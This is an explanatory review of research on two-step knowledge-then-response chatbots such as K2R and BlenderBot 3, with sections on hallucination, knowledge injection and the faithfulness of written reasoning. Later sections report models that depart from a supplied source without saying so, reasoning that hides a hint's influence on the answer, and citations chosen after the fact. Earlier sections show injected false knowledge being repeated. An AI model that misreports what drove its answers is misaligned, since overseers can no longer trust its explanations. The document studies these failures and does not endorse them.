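Human judges rated the explicit version better overall in 63.7% of comparisons and more engaging in 66.7%. Its lead on naturalness, 55.3% to 44.7%, was not significant. These results support choosing what to talk about before writing, and suggest that doing so needn't make replies dull. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the explicit version was given ten sample replies for the type of guess it had selected, while the implicit version was given one for each type. The guesses were also about feelings and motives, so the results don't show whether this step reduces factual errors.

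*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for factual errors. It studied models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Most of the questions were simple and needed a single fact, and the models had no documents to consult. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when it answered directly. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right.

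To test whether the listed facts themselves helped, the researchers extracted them, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the input with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% it reached with normal reasoning. Some of the benefit of writing first therefore comes from the extra computation.

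Answers were wrong more often when the reasoning contained a false fact. On the same set, 41.4% of answers were correct when every stated fact was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap exists because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. In a simulation that kept only reasoning with correct facts, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3%.

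Writing more before answering doesn't steadily reduce hallucination further. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models, including GPT-5. Longer reasoning often led to more false answers, mainly because models attempted questions they had declined when their reasoning was shorter. In one model, 95% of the new errors on a set of factual questions arose this way. K2R could not decline, because its knowledge model had to write something at every turn.

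Reasoning also can't replace documents. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly, but only 5–15% of those it hasn't stored. Reasoning works better when the answer is already in the input. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions that careful reading of the supplied text could answer, but raised them from 19.7% to 24.0% on questions about what would happen next. K2R's knowledge step is much closer to the reading task, because it mostly copies a sentence from a retrieved passage.

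## Can the knowledge step be read, edited and replaced?

K2R's knowledge step produces ordinary text, so a person can read it, rewrite it, or replace it with text from a different model. Adolphs and colleagues argue that this makes the system more interpretable, because the knowledge sequence shows what information a reply is based on and, when the reply is bad, whether the knowledge model or the response model caused the problem.

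### Reading the knowledge

Adolphs and colleagues' main evidence is that K2R's replies closely follow its own knowledge sequences, with a PKF1 of 76.4 on Wizard of Wikipedia. They contrast this with KF1, which was at most 29.2 for models that hadn't seen the wizard's chosen sentence. This comparison isn't fair, because KF1 also falls when a model picks a different fact from the wizard. It would be better to compare K2R's knowledge sequences with replies from a model that never saw them, but the paper doesn't report this.

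The husky conversation shows why this baseline matters, because BART's reply overlapped with K2R's knowledge sequence more than K2R's own reply did, even though BART never saw that sequence. The sequence was "Huskies are used in sled dog racing", and K2R's reply had a PKF1 of 0.57. BART replied "Yes, they are used for sled dog racing." That reply shares five words with the knowledge sequence, so the same formula gives 2 × 5 / (8 + 7) = 0.67.

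Coincidence probably can't explain most of the 76.4, though. With confidence conditioning, PKF1 fell to 37.9 when a low confidence score marked the knowledge as unreliable. Those replies still used the knowledge to some extent, so the overlap from a shared topic alone is probably below 37.9.

In a conversation about motivation, reading the knowledge sequence helps to locate an error. The wizard mentions two psychologists, "Mehr and Meyer", and the apprentice asks to hear about them. The knowledge model wrote a general definition of psychology, which gave the response model nothing to say about either person. Adolphs and colleagues rightly place the fault in the knowledge step, but the text doesn't show which part of that step failed. The retriever may have missed the right passage, perhaps because the wizard had misspelled "Maehr", or the knowledge model may have received the passage and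 not used it.

### Editing the knowledge

Knowledge injection tests more directly whether the reply depends on the knowledge sequence. The researchers replaced that sequence by hand and left the conversation unchanged. In the husky conversation, they wrote that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in arctic regions. The response model then replied, "Yes, they are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks."

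Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues also edited the knowledge for a question about when the Dallas Cowboys last won a playoff game. K2R originally generated "2014", the correct answer in the dataset, and gave that year in its reply. When the knowledge was changed to "several years ago", K2R replied that it thought the last win was several years ago. With "good chance next week", it replied that it didn't know when the last win was, but there was a good chance next week. The response model evidently does more than paste the text into a fixed sentence.

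These examples show that the knowledge text influences the reply, which word overlap alone can't establish. They also show that the response model, which was trained only on gold knowledge, will repeat a falsehood, so anyone who can correct the knowledge can also introduce errors into it.

Newer models don't always repeat what they are given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested three of them on texts they were told to follow. With what the study calls opposing sources, 65.1% of the reasoning from a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was departing from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. A response model like these might resist the Starbucks claim, but people could no longer rely on editing the knowledge to change the reply.

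The injections on LightWild show that much of a reply can come from somewhere other than the injected knowledge. When the chameleon asked the farmer how he was, the researchers injected the word "truck". The farmer replied that he was well and had been working hard to grow enough to feed his family for the next few months, but it was difficult with the truck not running. Only the truck, which doesn't belong in a fantasy world, came from the injected text.

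Adolphs and colleagues picked these examples themselves and don't report how often injections succeed. Their question-answering experiments come closer to a systematic test.

### Replacing the knowledge model

Natural Questions is a dataset of Google queries with short answers from Wikipedia. The researchers took a Fusion-in-Decoder model trained to answer these questions and used it as K2R's knowledge model. They reused the response model from the Wizard of Wikipedia experiments without further training, although it now received answers like "2014" instead of whole sentences.

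| System | Reply contains the correct answer | Reply contains the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 4.2% | – |
| One-step RAG | 13.8% | – |
| Question-answering model alone | 46.7% | – |
| K2R | 39.0% | 76.0% |
| K2R with filter | 46.3% | 96.8% |
| Response model given the correct answer | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| The same, with filter | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The one-step RAG model could search all the Wikipedia text it needed, but it was trained for chat rather than question answering. When asked about the Cowboys' last playoff win, it replied that it wasn't sure, but that they were the most valuable sports franchise in the world. K2R gave the correct answer almost three times as often, which is good evidence that the knowledge and response steps can come from different sources.

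Without the filter, K2R left the predicted answer out of about a quarter of its replies. The response model normally keeps three candidate replies as it writes. With the filter, it keeps 30, and the program picks the highest-ranked one that contains the predicted answer, if there is one. This brought K2R almost level with the question-answering model.

The filter also passes on more mistakes, because it makes replies follow the predicted knowledge more closely, and here that knowledge was wrong more often than not. Subtracting the first column from the second suggests that about 37% of K2R's replies contained a predicted answer but not the correct one, rising to about 50% with the filter. The filter therefore raised the share of replies with a correct answer by roughly 7 points and the share with an incorrect one by roughly 13, though some answers counted as incorrect may be correct answers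 in different words.

### Fluent answers and accurate ones

Crowdworkers then compared pairs of replies. Each question came after a short conversation on a related topic and began with "By the way". In one group of comparisons, the crowdworkers judged which speaker was more knowledgeable, with a paragraph containing the answer in view. They chose K2R over the question-answering model in 66.1% of pairs (72 of 109), even though K2R was no more accurate, with or without the filter. In a separate comparison, 66.9% preferred K2R for a long conversation.

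The raters' explanations suggest that many of them chose replies for their wording. One wrote "I prefer the longer reply", and another said K2R's response was more detailed. But to someone who asked when the Cowboys last won a playoff game, a full sentence giving the year is no more informative than "2014". Some raters who preferred the question-answering model praised it for being direct.

The raters may still have considered accuracy, since they chose the question-answering model over BART in 91.5% of pairs, despite its terse answers, and K2R over BART in 83.5%. When two replies give the same answer, a rater who has to choose one can reasonably prefer the better sentence. The paper doesn't separate these cases from those where only one reply was correct, so it is unclear how often raters chose a fluent wrong reply over a correct one. Still, a rating of "more knowledgeable" in this test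 doesn't measure accuracy. A two-step system with a weak knowledge model and a response model that writes well could make wrong answers more convincing.

### Questions about a fictional world

LightQA tests whether one system can both chat and answer questions about what has happened in a conversation. Adolphs and colleagues built it automatically from LightWild. One model summarized each conversation, and a program picked out names and noun phrases from the summary as possible answers. Another model wrote a question for each answer, and the researchers kept the question only if a third model could answer it from the summary. The question then became the last turn of the conversation.

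In one example, the chameleon asked what the farmer loves about the top of a tall tree. A single BART model trained on both chat and questions replied "the trees branches and leaves". K2R's knowledge model wrote "the view", and its response model turned this into "I love the view, it's so peaceful here".

K2R's replies contained the correct answer for 91.0% of questions, compared with 80.4% for the single model trained on both tasks. A BART model trained only on the questions reached 85.5%, but it was useless for chat. The metric counts a correct answer anywhere in the reply, so it may slightly favor K2R's longer replies.

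When K2R's knowledge and response models had both trained only on LightWild, the system scored 38.1%. Adding the questions to only the knowledge model's training data raised this to 91.0%, while F1 on ordinary chat hardly changed (16.6 before, 16.5 after). This is the paper's clearest evidence that one part can be replaced without disturbing the other, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of style.

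### What the text can leave out

The response model sees the conversation as well as the knowledge sequence, so it can bypass the knowledge. Researchers have studied the same problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for written reasoning C to reflect how a model gets from a prompt P to an answer A:

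- sufficiency: C largely determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low
- completeness: once C is known, the prompt tells almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
- necessity: changing C changes the answer

In K2R, P is the conversation, C is the knowledge sequence and A is the reply. The injections are evidence of necessity. Completeness can't fully hold, because the response model needs the conversation to know what it is replying to. It matters more whether the facts in the reply come from the knowledge sequence. On Natural Questions, 24% of K2R's replies didn't contain the predicted answer. Unless the answer was there in different words, the content of those replies came from the conversation or from the response model's own parameters.

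Jia and colleagues also tested two models on difficult science questions with a hint added to the prompt. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning included an acknowledgement of its influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. In the remaining cases, a reader would not have learned from the reasoning that the hint had influenced the answer.

Even when the reasoning influences the answer, it can be hard to tell which parts matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of their solutions to math problems and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. In one solution, a self-check raised that rate from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier step that looked much the same had no effect. In their main test of a small Qwen3 model, only 1.8% of steps changed the rate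 by more than 10 percentage points. Other language models were poor at picking out those steps from the text.

K2R is easier to interpret in this respect because its knowledge sequence is a better guide to the reply than a long chain of reasoning often is to an answer. The knowledge sequence is the only intermediate text. In the standard version, a separate model writes it before the response model starts, so it can't be a justification for a reply that the response model has already chosen. The response model also learned in training to rely on this text. The argument is weaker for the variant with shared parameters, where one network writes both texts.

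But the knowledge sequence doesn't explain why the knowledge model chose that fact. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion, and by that standard K2R explains only its second step, from knowledge to response. The sequence also doesn't identify its source, and there may not be a single one, because the knowledge model can draw on several passages at once. A reader can search Wikipedia for a sentence the model copied word for word, but a false mixture of two passages may look just as plausible.

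Asking the model to cite its source would help only partly. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, then ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman TV episode. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases, even though the original passage was still available.

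### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot with a knowledge step (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It builds on K2R and SeeKeR, and its largest version has 175 billion parameters. Like SeeKeR, it uses one model for most of the steps, but it first decides whether to search the internet and whether to consult its long-term memory of the conversation. If it searches, it writes a query and then a knowledge sequence based on the results. If it uses neither search nor memory, it picks out a relevant name or thing from the conversation, much like K2R's noun phrases.

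The group trained the knowledge step to copy from documents to make it less likely to make things up. As with SeeKeR, they replaced freely worded answers with the closest document sentence and dropped poor matches. This left 281,658 of the 808,731 examples in one large question-answering dataset.

The interface's "Look Inside" feature let users click on a message to see the search query, the document the chatbot had selected and the knowledge it had extracted. It also showed what the chatbot had stored in its long-term memory. Unlike with K2R, users could trace the knowledge to a source, but they still couldn't see why the chatbot had selected a particular document.

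Copying didn't make the replies more truthful than those of a strong model without search. On questions about recent news, judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date than InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%. They found the two about equally truthful (51% to 49%). InstructGPT often avoided errors by replying that it hadn't heard anything about the topic. BlenderBot 3 more often copied from its search results, including some that were wrong or out of date.

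### Correcting the step that failed

If people can tell which step went wrong, their corrections should be more useful for training. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, a companion study to BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers asked chatbots for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. When a reply was bad, they identified the problem and corrected it. They wrote a better search query if the chatbot needed one, marked the relevant part of the search results if it should have used them better, or wrote a better reply if the problem was something else. The chatbot used a corrected query or piece of knowledge on its next turn, which is a practical use of knowledge injection.

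The researchers then trained SeeKeR and BlenderBot 2 on the corrections. In the table, "replies" means training on corrected final replies only, and "steps" means training on corrections to the individual steps. The last three columns give the share of turns with each type of fault.

| Model | Corrections | Good replies | Search query | Use of results | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | none | 33.2% | 12.1% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
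| BlenderBot 2 | replies | 40.3% | 11.6% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| BlenderBot 2 | steps | 42.0% | 8.4% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| SeeKeR | none | 49.3% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| SeeKeR | replies | 52.2% | 11.1% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| SeeKeR | steps | 56.7% | 8.6% | 10.5% | 12.2% |

Correcting the steps raised SeeKeR's share of good replies by 7.4 points, compared with 2.9 for correcting only the replies. Some of this difference may come from having more data, since the crowdworkers had corrected about 12,000 queries and uses of search results but only 6,601 replies. The types of fault are more informative. Both models wrote better queries after training on corrected ones, but only SeeKeR got better at using its search results. BlenderBot 2 has no knowledge step to correct, so the researchers had to train it to write out the marked text as an extra task. Its faults in using search results rose from 18.6%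 to 20.8%.

These crowdworkers were paid to diagnose each fault. Xu and colleagues warn that asking ordinary users for such detailed feedback might put them off using the chatbot. In the public version of BlenderBot 3, users who disliked a message could mark it as off topic, incorrect or rude, for example, but the menu had no options for identifying which step had failed.
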